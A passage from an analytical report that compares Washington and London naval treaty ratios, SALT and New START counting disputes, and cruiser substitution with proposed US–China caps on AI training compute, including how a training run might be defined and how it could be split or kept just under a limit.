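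The restriction was probably worth more to Japan than another ten points of tonnage. American planners reckoned that a battle fleet lost about a tenth of its strength for every thousand miles it steamed from its base. By that estimate, an American fleet of ten units sailing the nearly 5,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to Manila would arrive with the strength of five or six and meet a Japanese fleet of six. Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann, who concluded that the treaty protected the home territories of both countries and gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters".

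*The Naval Ratio*, a newspaper report of the time in Papers Past, called Japan's acceptance of the ratio unconditional. But the historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes a bargain over the islands, and the Americans probably would not have agreed to Article XIX without one.

Japan also won the right to keep the Mutsu, which the Americans had listed for scrapping as unfinished, and gave up an older battleship instead. To restore the balance, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain gained the right to build two. Because the ratio was fixed, the concession over one Japanese ship raised all three countries' ceilings by 5 per cent. The Spectator (1921) had reported ceilings of 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for Japan, and these rose to 525,000 and 315,000.

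The ships that the treaty let each power keep did not quite match the ratio. Japan could keep 301,320 tons, 57 per cent of the 525,850 tons that the United States would have after finishing its two battleships.

### The ratio in Japanese politics

Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, a naval adviser at Washington who was unrelated to the navy minister, opposed the settlement. Dingman reports that he swore "war with America starts today!" when Japan accepted 60 per cent. After the minister died in 1923, Katō Kanji built a faction that demanded 70 per cent in any later treaty. Sadao Asada's *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how this opposition grew, particularly among officers of the Naval General Staff.

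The two governments also disagreed about how far the ratio extended. Hughes had also proposed 5:5:3 for cruisers, destroyers, submarines and aircraft carriers, and Katō Tomosaburō had told the conference that Japan accepted the American proposals in principle. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State*, the Japanese ambassador insisted in 1929 that the delegates had only expressed general agreement and had not committed Japan to any ratio for these smaller ships.

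The London conference of 1930 produced a compromise very close to the navy's demand. Japan received 69.75 per cent of the American tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines together, but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, the type its admirals cared about most. The United States agreed to build its heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan would still have 72 per cent as many in 1935, when the powers were due to meet again. Katō Kanji, chief of the naval staff, fought the compromise until the emperor intervened for a settlement. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi pushed the treaty through. A nationalist shot him a few weeks later, and he eventually died of the wound.

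Katō's allies then drove the treaty's supporters out of senior posts. According to *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity campaign, journalists friendly to each faction had argued its case during the 1920s, and from mid-1933 the navy joined the public debate directly. It now wanted a "common upper limit", the same ceiling for Japan, Britain and the United States, and Japan left the treaties when the other two would not agree.

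The ratio was only one cause of this. The Depression had hurt Japan badly, the army had seized Manchuria, and Japan had walked out of the League of Nations. Katō's faction had also raised its demand from 70 per cent to equality, so a better ratio in 1922 might have brought only a few quieter years. But the smaller number was easy for the treaty's opponents to attack, and its supporters had to defend it year after year. Dingman thinks that by 1936 naval strength had become a measure of status as well as of safety.

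### SALT I and the American objection to a smaller number

Fifty years after the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States itself accepted the lower ceiling in the SALT I Interim Agreement. The agreement was a freeze that set no totals for land-based missiles and simply barred both sides from starting new silos after 1 July 1972. Each side could add submarine tubes above a stated level only by retiring older launchers. Counting those replacements, the Soviet Union could have 2,358 launchers and the United States 1,710.

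The next table adds what the agreement did not count. The figures for bombers and warheads are approximate American estimates from 1972.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers allowed | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Long-range bombers, not limited | about 450 | about 140 |
| Warheads on all these forces, not limited | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |

The Nixon administration defended the gap in launchers by arguing that the Soviet Union was adding well over a hundred a year, while the United States had no programme that would add any before the agreement expired in 1977. In its view, the freeze stopped Soviet building without requiring the United States to give up anything. The United States could keep fitting MIRVs to its existing missiles, and the agreement did not cover bombers.

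Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, thought this advantage would be temporary. Soviet missiles were larger and more numerous, so they could carry more warheads once Soviet engineers had mastered MIRVs. He proposed an amendment to Congress's resolution approving the agreement, asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to levels below the Soviet ones. The Senate adopted the amendment in September 1972 by 56 votes to 35.

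The amendment did not legally bind the president, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so American negotiators had good reason to treat it as a condition. Like the Japanese admirals, Jackson objected to a lower number despite real compensation elsewhere. In his case it was in warheads and bombers, which a voter comparing two totals would not see.

### Equal totals at Vladivostok

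President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met near Vladivostok in November 1974 and agreed on equal limits for the next treaty. Each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Bombers now counted toward the total, and each government could choose its own mix within it.

The equal ceilings depended on a concession from each side. The Soviet Union dropped its demand that the total include American aircraft based in Europe, some of which could reach Soviet territory. The United States dropped its demand that the Soviet Union reduce its force of about 300 very large missiles, a type the Americans did not have.

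The ceiling of 2,400 suited the Soviet Union, which had the larger force. Soviet forces were already close to that number and American forces were roughly 200 below it, so the agreement required almost no reductions and allowed the United States to build more. Jackson, who had demanded equality, complained that the ceiling was too high. Negotiators who need the same figure for everyone will tend to settle near the size of the larger force, because the party that holds it has to consent.

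### Whether equal numbers are fairer

Equal totals leave out much of what makes forces equal. A Soviet heavy missile and a much smaller American Minuteman each counted as one launcher. Soviet submarines had to travel long distances to reach their patrol areas, often through waters that NATO watched. American submarines used bases in Scotland, Spain and Guam, so the United States could keep more of its missile tubes within range at any time. Britain and France had their own nuclear missiles pointed at the Soviet Union, while none of Moscow's allies had any pointed at the United States. In 1972 the Soviet delegation claimed the right to extra submarines if America's allies built more, and the American delegation rejected the claim.

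Some of these differences favoured one side and some the other, and there was no agreed way to weigh a forward base against a large missile. Japan's case shows that ratios can be a very poor measure of strength. With the islands unfortified, its 60 per cent may have given it the stronger position in its own waters, where parity would have threatened both America and Britain.

Still, an equal ceiling has a practical advantage over an accurate ratio, because governments don't have to justify it at home. The case for an unequal ceiling depends on facts that change, such as who has MIRVs. This helps to explain why SALT II and both START treaties set equal ceilings, as did the CFE Treaty for the two alliances. Equal ceilings fit best where the forces are already close in size. In 1974 the Soviet and American arsenals were close enough that neither side had to give up much to reach the same total,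 which was not true of the American and Japanese fleets in 1921.

### American and Chinese shares of compute

The United States and China are further apart in compute than the naval powers were in tonnage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had catalogued, and China about 15 per cent. The catalogue covered only some 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese owners may disclose less, so the true shares could differ a good deal. The economist Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* that American companies still lead in compute in 2026.

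A country's share also depends on which compute counts as its own. Chinese developers have rented advanced chips in data centres outside China, and *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times column, describes this as deliberate American policy. A treaty could assign such chips to the country of the data centre, the owner or the developer, and the choice would change China's starting figure. Data centres under construction raise the same problem as Hughes's half-built ships.

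One numerical ratio already exists, though China did not negotiate it. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, on condition that the volume stay within 50 per cent of US sales. This rule limits the flow of one product and does not cap either country's total stock. Beijing reportedly intended to approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances.

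If the 2025 estimate is correct, the American stock is five times China's. With the American stock set at 100 units and China's at 20, the possible ceilings are as follows.

| Type of ceiling | United States | China | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on total compute | 100 | 20 | The fivefold gap stays |
| 5:3 ratio, with no American cuts | 100 | 60 | China may triple its stock |
| Equal totals, with no American cuts | 100 | 100 | China may grow fivefold |
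| Equal cap on each training run | No limit | No limit | Same largest run; the United States can do five times as many |

A freeze is the easiest of these for Washington to accept and the hardest for Beijing. If China stayed at 20 units, the United States would have to give up two-thirds of its stock under a 5:3 ratio and four-fifths under equal totals. If the United States gave up nothing, either arrangement would allow China to build more, but China could do so only if it made or bought enough chips.

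In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein object to a freeze on the grounds that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to bring about a deal that binds both countries.

Smith expects nearly the opposite, that China will be more willing to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. The two views are partly compatible, since an American lead could give China a reason to negotiate, while terms that made the lead permanent could give it a reason to refuse. The naval case supports both points. Before the 1921 conference, President Warren Harding had planned to threaten the other powers with a naval race if they refused to limit their fleets, and the American ships under construction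 made the threat credible. Japan signed, but its navy spent the next decade trying to undo the ratio.

Chinese officials may also distrust the Cold War precedent. In the Townhall column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the writer recalls mentioning Soviet–American nuclear coordination to a Chinese counterpart in Beijing, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that citing SALT may not reassure everyone.

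An equal cap on each training run best avoids the problem of rank, and both drafts described earlier, Miotti's and that of Scher and colleagues, use one. The treaty would give neither country a lower limit than the other, and both have far more chips than a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP needs. The United States would give up more in practice, because its companies would lose the ability to train bigger models than their Chinese competitors can.

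China would still be behind in everything the cap doesn't limit. The United States could run more experiments below the limit and serve more users with finished models. It could also scale up training faster if the agreement collapsed. A run of 10^27 FLOP that took China 100 days with all its chips would take the United States about 20, if it could use its larger stock equally well.

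## Disputes over which weapons a ceiling covered

How much a ceiling restrains a state depends on which of its weapons count. A ceiling covers only the class of weapons that the negotiators have defined. A weapon just outside that class can be nearly as useful as one inside it, and the ceiling does not limit how many a state can build.

Disputes over whether a ceiling covers a weapon have three sources. Some weapons fit two descriptions, only one of which would make them count toward the ceiling. Designers build some weapons to fall just outside the definition. Other weapons are of a kind the drafters did not foresee, so no definition fits them well.

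### Weapons that fitted two descriptions

The ceiling agreed at Vladivostok covered heavy bombers but not medium ones, which led to a dispute over the Soviet Tupolev-22M, called Backfire by NATO. The bomber could attack Western Europe and return, but it could reach the United States only by refuelling in the air or by flying one way and landing somewhere like Cuba. American officials emphasised its capabilities, while Soviet officials emphasised its intended use. A history of the talks from the Aerospace Corporation (2021) lists Backfire and cruise missiles as the two fundamental disagreements in 1975. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States offered to leave both for a later treaty, but the Soviets refused.

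The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, which the American Presidency Project publishes with its side documents, counted four existing types of aircraft as heavy bombers. A future type would also count if it could do a heavy bomber's job "in a manner similar or superior" to theirs. Backfire was not on the list. Two days before the signing in June 1979, Leonid Brezhnev gave President Jimmy Carter a written statement that Backfire was a medium-range bomber. He promised that the Soviet Union would not extend Backfire's range to reach American territory, including by refuelling in flight, and would not raise its production rate. He then confirmed that the rate would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty.

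At that rate, the Soviet Union could have built nearly 200 more Backfires before the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985, and none would have counted toward the ceiling of 2,250. The American FB-111, a medium bomber that could reach the Soviet Union with refuelling, did not count either. The side statement limited the Backfire's range and numbers, which were Washington's two concerns, without requiring Moscow to classify it as a heavy bomber. The two governments used the same method alongside START I in 1991, when the Soviet Union declared that it would keep no more than 300 Backfires in its air force and 200 in its navy.

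The dispute over the SS-19 missile arose because the *Interim Agreement* did not define "heavy". Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. According to the Aerospace Corporation history, this was meant to stop the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9, the largest it had in 1972. But the Soviet delegation refused to define the term. On the day of signing, the American delegation announced that it would treat as heavy any missile with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service, but this statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

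Soviet engineers were already developing the SS-19, which first flew in 1973. It was about 50 percent larger than the light SS-11 and could deliver more than three times the payload. The Soviet Union put it into rebuilt SS-11 silos. Under the American definition the SS-19 was a heavy missile, but the Soviet government regarded it as a modernised light missile, which the agreement allowed.

The rule on silos did not settle the matter, because the two delegations had agreed that a silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent but not whether the limit applied to one dimension or to each. A 15 per cent increase in diameter alone adds 32 per cent to a silo's volume (1.15² = 1.32), while the same increase in both diameter and depth adds 52 per cent (1.15³ = 1.52).

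In November 1975 an American paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still listed the definition of a heavy missile as unresolved. The negotiators eventually defined one as any missile with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the SS-19, which they named as the heaviest light missile in service. They also limited increases in a silo's volume to 32 per cent. The United States got a clear boundary, but only by accepting the SS-19, which it had objected to, as a light missile.

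Under New START, the United States and Russia disagreed about when a converted launcher stopped counting toward the limits. The treaty removed a launcher from the count once its owner destroyed it or converted it so that it could not fire a nuclear weapon. To meet its limits, the United States disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines and removed the nuclear equipment from 41 B-52H bombers. Russia said it could not confirm that these launchers were unusable, because the United States might be able to reverse the changes. It also objected to four silos that the Americans had reclassified as training launchers, and claimed in 2018 that the United States was 101 launchers over its limit. American officials answered that the treaty required them to make the launchers incapable of nuclear use but did not require the conversion to be irreversible. The two sides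 had not resolved this when the treaty expired.

### Weapons designed to fall just outside

At Washington in 1922 the naval powers defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons designed exclusively to carry aircraft. Smaller carriers therefore did not count toward a navy's carrier tonnage, which for Japan was 81,000 tons. In 1929 Japan laid down the Ryūjō, a carrier planned at about 8,000 tons. The ship clearly fell outside the definition, so the other powers had to change it. The 1930 London treaty, as reproduced by NavWeaps, defines a carrier as a ship built to carry aircraft "whatever its displacement". Once the Ryūjō's tonnage counted, Japan added a second hangar to fit more aircraft. This made the ship top-heavy, and the navy later had to rebuild it.

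The powers also needed rules to maintain the new boundary between carriers and cruisers. They barred carriers of 10,000 tons or less from mounting guns above 6.1 inches, because such ships would have been cruisers with flight decks. They allowed landing decks on up to a quarter of each navy's cruiser tonnage without counting those ships as carriers. The American navy designed a ship of this kind but never built it. Japan found another way around the carrier limit with the Taigei, a submarine support ship designed for quick conversion to an aircraft carrier. It became a carrier in 1942.

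The 1930 treaty also divided cruisers by the size of their guns. It allowed Japan twelve cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, all of which were already built or under construction, and another 100,450 tons of cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less. From 1931 Japan used part of this tonnage for the four ships of the Mogami class, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. The designers planned the gun mountings so that 8-inch turrets could replace the originals.

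The treaty classified a cruiser by the guns it carried, regardless of what it might carry later, so the Mogamis were light cruisers when they entered service. Japan rearmed them with ten 8-inch guns each in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had expired. Two later ships, which Japan had begun as light cruisers, also received 8-inch guns. Japan therefore entered the Second World War with 18 heavy cruisers instead of 12. The ceiling held while the treaty was in force, but Japan used those years to prepare a 50 per cent increase.

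The SALT II negotiators handled a similar problem better. The Soviet SS-20 missile could not reach the United States from Soviet territory, so it fell outside the treaty, which covered land-based missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres. But it consisted of the first two stages of the SS-16, a three-stage intercontinental missile, so the Soviet Union might have been able to turn SS-20s into SS-16s by adding a stage. It therefore agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16 or make its third stage. A comparable rule in 1930 would have banned mountings larger than a cruiser's declared guns required.

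A state can also move a weapon into a different treaty category without altering it, as the Soviet Union did when it reclassified army units under the CFE Treaty.

### Weapons nobody had foreseen

New START covered land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. In March 2018 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, announced several new nuclear weapons, not all of which fitted these categories:

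- Sarmat, a very large ballistic missile;
- Avangard, a warhead that glides through the upper atmosphere after a missile has launched it;
- Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile;
- Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

Russia accepted that Sarmat and Avangard would count under New START. Avangard rode on the old SS-19, whose launchers the treaty already covered, and Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors in 2019. Russia argued that Poseidon and Burevestnik were outside the treaty because they were not ballistic missiles, launchers or bombers, while the United States wanted them covered. Article V let each side raise any new kind of strategic weapon in the treaty's joint commission but did not oblige the other side to agree to a limit. The treaty expired in 2026 without covering either weapon, which probably did little damage because Russia had not deployed them in significant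 numbers by then.

### What counts as training

A compute cap has to define a training run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports disagreement about whether to count only pre-training or also post-training and inference (the use of a finished model). Scher and colleagues count pre-training and post-training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They leave out prompting, which does not change the model.

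The preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Aguirre would add the compute of any larger model from which the new model was distilled.

These choices can decide whether a model is legal. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^23 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 3 × 10^23 to run an older model that writes synthetic data. The older model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

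| What counts | Total in FLOP | Under a cap of 10^24? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7 × 10^23 | Yes |
| All training of the new model, as Scher and colleagues propose | 9 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Synthetic data as well, as in the AI Act | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |
| The older model's training as well, as Aguirre proposes | 4.2 × 10^24 | No |

Generating synthetic data is hard to classify, as the Backfire bomber was, because it is inference if judged by what the chips are doing and training if judged by its purpose. Reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity, since much of the computation runs the model to produce attempts and only some of it adjusts the parameters. Scher and colleagues' wording probably covers both, but a developer could claim that the attempts were inference. Inspectors would need to know how the output was used, since chip activity alone might not show the difference.

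A developer could also design runs to stay under the limit, as Japan did with its cruisers. Scher and colleagues limit post-training of older models to 10^23 FLOP a run, but their definition of a run has no rule for adding up successive runs. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model might therefore count as ten legal runs or as one illegal run of 9 × 10^23. Each run would still need written approval because it exceeds 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors could refuse the later ones.

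Splitting a run between sites is harder to prevent. About 290 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and they would fit into about eighteen of the small clusters that the draft leaves unmonitored. To stop this, Scher and colleagues treat chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together over a network. They also limit the memory in an unmonitored cluster, because distributed training needs memory as well as speed. The rule on chips that work together would cover eighteen linked clusters, but inspectors would still have to discover the link.

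Early drafters did not provide for gains from using more compute at inference. Miotti published his draft in November 2023, less than a year before OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The model gave better answers when it used more compute on a question. Daley notes that a cap on training misses such gains. Aguirre's limit on running speed would slow the model down but would not limit how long it runs.

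### Drafting devices and whether they transfer

Agreed definitions worked best when negotiators named the items or measured them against an existing one. In SALT II, they agreed not to count 177 disused American silos or the Tupolev-142, a submarine-hunting aircraft closely related to a listed bomber. They defined a heavy missile by comparison with the SS-19. Scher and colleagues similarly express a chip cluster's speed in H100s. Comparison should also work well for chips, because inspectors can test a chip's speed and the manufacturer fixes its maximum.

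Training methods are harder to list because researchers keep inventing new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards new kinds of AI that fell outside the definition. They therefore define AI so broadly that they admit the wording may need narrowing to exclude spellcheckers. Their list of approved methods for larger runs also reverses the usual default by forbidding a new method until the agreement's technical body has considered it. New START had the opposite default, and Poseidon stayed outside it because Russia did not agree to include it. Under the stricter default, harmless methods would have to wait for approval too.

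Exhibitions, at which one side shows a weapon to the other, established what an object was but not what its owner might do with it later. Russian inspectors could examine a disabled submarine tube and still doubt that it would stay disabled. An exhibition would work for a chip or a data centre, but developers can change training code after inspectors have seen it. Scher and colleagues propose what amounts to continuous monitoring of the training run, with developers submitting their code and data beforehand, agreeing in advance on small changes, and handing over saved copies of the model on request.

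Standing commissions gave the two sides a private place to raise complaints. In 1973 Soviet officials objected to shelters that the United States had put over Minuteman silos during construction, because the shelters blocked the view from satellites. The Americans eventually changed the shelters, and the SALT II negotiators banned any that impeded verification. The commissions worked less well when one side was determined to keep the disputed weapon, because neither side could outvote the other.

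The technical body that Scher and colleagues propose would have slightly more power. Its director could immediately change the FLOP limits or the allowed size of an unmonitored cluster if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States or China could veto the change in the Council to keep a loophole open.

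## Cruisers after the battleship cap

In 1922 five naval powers signed a treaty that capped their total tonnage of battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers, but not of cruisers, the middle-sized ships that scouted for the battle fleet and patrolled trade routes. Each cruiser was limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many as it liked. By the end of 1930 the five signatories had begun fifty cruisers at or near that maximum. Critics of arms control often cite this as an example of substitution, a shift of effort from a capped quantity to an uncapped one.

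### Why cruisers had no total

Hughes's opening proposal in 1921 included tonnage limits for smaller ships. The United States and Britain would each have been allowed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan 270,000, with a separate allowance for submarines.

The conference gave up on these totals because Britain and France disagreed about submarines. Britain wanted to abolish them, because German submarines had brought it close to defeat in 1917. The French saw them as the best defence for a weaker navy. France had just accepted 175,000 tons of capital ships, half of what its chief naval delegate had asked for, and it demanded 90,000 tons of submarines, far more than it had. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, replied that in that case Britain could not limit the ships that hunted submarines.

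The British did not regret the failure to limit total cruiser tonnage. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, shows that Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, had opposed a ratio for cruisers from the start. Beatty argued that Britain's needs depended on the length of its trade routes, whatever other navies had. Hall thinks the British would have had to reject the limit themselves if the French had not done so first. The Americans came away believing that Britain had accepted equality in cruisers, which caused trouble five years later.

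Cruisers also seemed less urgent than battleships. Most of the navies had more small ships left over from the war than they could afford to man.

### How the maximum became the standard

Most cruisers in 1918 weighed 3,000 to 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. During the war Britain had begun building the much larger Hawkins class, which weighed 9,750 tons and carried seven 7.5-inch guns, and the United States was preparing to build similar ships. The British did not want to scrap their newest cruisers, so the delegates at Washington set the cruiser limit just above their size, at no less than twice the tonnage of most cruisers.

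Navies then built cruisers up to the limit. An 8-inch gun fired a 250-pound shell more than 14 miles, while a 6-inch gun fired a 100-pound shell about 10 miles, so a larger cruiser could fire on a smaller one before the smaller one could reply. Because total cruiser tonnage was not capped, a navy that chose the larger ship used up no allowance and only had to find the money.

A critic writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 1931 thought that European navies' wartime experience gave no reason to build cruisers with 8-inch guns. The 6-inch gun fired two or three times as fast, so it was better at stopping a torpedo attack, and many light cruisers could outrun the new ships. Navies wanted them, he wrote, "because they are the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class" and because other navies had them. He expected other types of ship to become more expensive in response. Aircraft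 carriers would need 8-inch guns and either great speed or stronger protection, and destroyers would have to grow. His argument about carriers did not last, because they came to rely on their aircraft for defence.

A cap on the compute of each training run would work like the cruiser rule, which limited the tonnage of each ship, so developers who could afford it would probably train many models just under the cap. This matters less if the cap marks the point where danger begins, as its advocates intend. The negotiators chose the 10,000-ton limit to spare a few existing ships, not to mark such a point.

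### Cruisers begun from 1922 to 1930

The table counts ships by the year their keels were laid. The British figure includes two cruisers for Australia, and the French figure for smaller cruisers leaves out a training ship and a minelayer. The last column uses TIME's 1927 estimate of about $10 million a ship.

| Navy | Cruisers with guns of about 8 inches | First one begun | Smaller cruisers | Rough cost of the 8-inch ships |
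|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15 | 1924 | 1 | $150 million |
| Japan | 12 | 1922 | 4 | $120 million |
| United States | 11 | 1926 | 0 | $110 million |
| France | 6 | 1924 | 3 | $60 million |
| Italy | 6 | 1925 | 6 | $60 million |
| Total | 50 | | 14 | $500 million |

The cost figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. *Economists Routed*, a September 1925 article in the Auckland Star, put each new British cruiser at about £3 million, or roughly $14.5 million at the exchange rate of the time. Some ships were smaller than the limit, and others secretly exceeded it.

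The Auckland Star was early to predict a new race, "with cruisers taking the place of battleships". Britain had just decided on four more 10,000-ton cruisers after a Cabinet fight between advocates of economy and of a big navy. The newspaper counted 40 modern cruisers in the British navy, 19 in the Japanese and 9 in the American.

### The failure at Geneva in 1927

The Americans had built no cruisers during the war and were slow to start afterwards. By mid-1927, according to TIME, they had two 8-inch-gun cruisers under construction, while Britain had 14 built or building. Congress had authorised eight in 1924, but President Calvin Coolidge left the last three out of his budget. Congress put the money back, and supporters of a bigger navy tried to authorise ten more.

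Coolidge hoped that a treaty would remove the need to build cruisers. He invited the other four Washington powers to extend their ratios to smaller ships. France refused because it wanted to negotiate on armies, navies and air forces together and feared having to accept equality with Italy. Italy also declined. The British, American and Japanese delegations met in Geneva on 20 June 1927.

The Americans proposed limiting cruisers to a total of 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 tons for Japan. Each navy could choose the size of its ships within its total. The British wanted the 5:5:3 ratio only for 8-inch-gun cruisers. All other new cruisers would be limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns, and their numbers would depend on each country's needs.

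The Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy, said Britain needed 70 cruisers. It assigned 25 to the battle fleet, on a formula of five cruisers for every three battleships, and 45 to the protection of trade. About twelve of those 45 would be refitting or refuelling at any time, leaving 33 to cover 80,000 miles of trade routes, or one for roughly every 2,500 miles. The Admiralty applied similar formulae to the other navies, measuring their trade by the shipping at sea on a given day, and allotted 47 cruisers to the United States and 21 to Japan.

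Small adjustments to the numbers could not have reconciled the two plans. Under a ceiling of 300,000 tons, a navy could have 30 cruisers of 10,000 tons or 40 of 7,500 tons. Britain could have kept within the ceiling with its 70 only if they averaged less than 4,300 tons. The British delegation calculated that the American plan would leave the empire with about 30 cruisers (Szudarek 2014, *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*).

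Geography explains much of the disagreement. Britain had fuelling bases along the world's main trade routes, so it could use small ships, while the United States had few bases and needed ships that could carry more fuel. The Naval Institute's writer estimated that the Americans needed ships of 9,000 tons or more where the British could manage with 6,500.

Hall points out weaknesses in the British case. Submarines had done the most damage to British trade in the war, and destroyers had proved more effective than cruisers against them. Britain had also laid down fourteen 8-inch-gun cruisers by the end of 1927, which made its plea for small ships look insincere.

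Neither government had done the diplomatic groundwork. The British hoped to surprise the Americans, as Hughes had surprised the British in 1921, and Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin forbade one of his delegates to reveal the plan beforehand. The American State Department thought preliminary talks were unnecessary. Poor coordination within each government made things worse. The American Admiral Hilary Jones claimed 25 large cruisers when American plans were for 18, and Secretary of State Frank Kellogg knew nothing of the claim until the British ambassador raised it with him.

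The British and Japanese delegates nearly reached a compromise that would have allowed Britain 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, plus another 25 percent in old ships, and limited 8-inch-gun cruisers to twelve for Britain and eight for Japan. Beatty rejected it in London because he would not accept American equality in every class of ship. The conference ended on 4 August without an agreement, and Lord Cecil, one of the two chief British delegates, resigned from the government in protest. In February 1929 the US Congress authorised fifteen more cruisers.

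### The two gun classes of 1930

At the London Naval Conference of 1930, both sides compromised, partly to save money. Britain lowered its requirement from 70 cruisers to 50, and the United States settled for 18 large cruisers instead of 25. The negotiators divided cruisers by gun size and gave each class its own ceiling.

| | Guns above 6.1 inches | Guns of 6.1 inches or less |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 ships, 180,000 tons | 143,500 tons |
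| Britain | 15 ships, 146,800 tons | 192,200 tons |
| Japan | 12 ships, 108,400 tons | 100,450 tons |

They also agreed an exchange rate between the classes. The United States could give up to three of its 18 heavy cruisers and replace each with 15,166 tons of light cruisers, which had smaller guns. A ton of heavy cruiser was therefore worth about a ton and a half of light cruiser. If the Americans gave up all three, their total came to 339,000 tons, the same as Britain's. At Geneva, delegates had argued over which kind of ship both countries should build. The exchange rate let each country build the kind that suited it and still claim equality.

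The ceilings stopped the three navies from adding heavy cruisers beyond the agreed numbers, but they did not bind France or Italy. The three navies' light cruisers now had a limit on their guns but could still weigh 10,000 tons. The United States answered Japan's Mogami class with the Brooklyn class, which carried fifteen 6-inch guns on nearly 10,000 tons. Britain, which had argued for 7,500 tons at Geneva, built the Southampton class at about 9,100 tons. As with heavy cruisers, designers moved towards the largest ship the rules allowed, but each navy now had a limit on total tonnage, so building larger ships meant building fewer.

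### What the navies would have built without a treaty

The critics' argument depends on what would have happened without the 1922 treaty. The navies had planned large building programmes. Beatty argued that by 1925 the United States would have twelve capital ships of the newest designs and Japan eight, while Britain would have only the Hood unless it built more. The Admiralty therefore asked for eight new ships at a cost of £84 million.

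But governments were already cutting back such plans. The British navy's budget for 1921 included only £2.5 million for new capital ships, enough for preparatory work on four. Jon Hoffman, a Marine officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, points out that Congress had rejected President Woodrow Wilson's plan to double the 1916 building programme, slowed the programme itself and cut the navy's crews. Japan was spending close to a third of its state budget on its navy by 1921 and could hardly have kept that up. Without a treaty, the battleship race would probably have continued, but more slowly than the admirals wanted.

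Cruisers would probably have grown even without the Washington Treaty. The large Hawkins class existed before the conference, and Hall thinks that cruisers built to fight other cruisers faced the same pressure to grow as battleships. The negotiators paused that growth at 10,000 tons and gave every navy the same size to aim for. Without that limit, some cruisers might have grown larger, while navies short of money might have built more small ones.

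The treaty's effect on the number of cruisers built varied by country. The case that navies substituted cruisers for battleships is strongest for Japan. The treaty limited its navy to 60 per cent of American battleship strength, and its planners wanted cruisers, destroyers and submarines to wear down an American fleet on its way across the Pacific. The treaty therefore gave Japan a reason to build cruisers and freed the money to do so. The United States gave up the most capital-ship tonnage, yet it did not begin an 8-inch-gun cruiser for more than four years after signing. Money saved on battleships went to cruisers only if politicians wanted more naval power and were willing to pay for it.

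### Whether the cruiser race was smaller

The cruiser race was clearly smaller by weight than the capital ship race before it. Fifty cruisers at 10,000 tons each would total 500,000 tons. In 1921 the United States and Japan alone were building about 800,000 tons of capital ships that they later gave up, excluding the three battleships they were allowed to keep. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the treaty reduced building, since the two countries might not have finished all of those ships.

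The saving in money is less certain. Britain's fifteen heavy cruisers cost £2 million to £3 million each, or £30 million to £45 million in total, roughly half the price of the Admiralty's eight capital ships. But the Cabinet had started only four of those eight, which would have cost £42 million at the same average price. Britain also built two battleships under the treaty, Nelson and Rodney, for about £7.5 million each. Together with the cruisers, they cost between £45 million and £60 million, more than the four capital ships would have. If Britain saved money, it did so by not building the ships it would have needed later to keep up with American and Japanese building.

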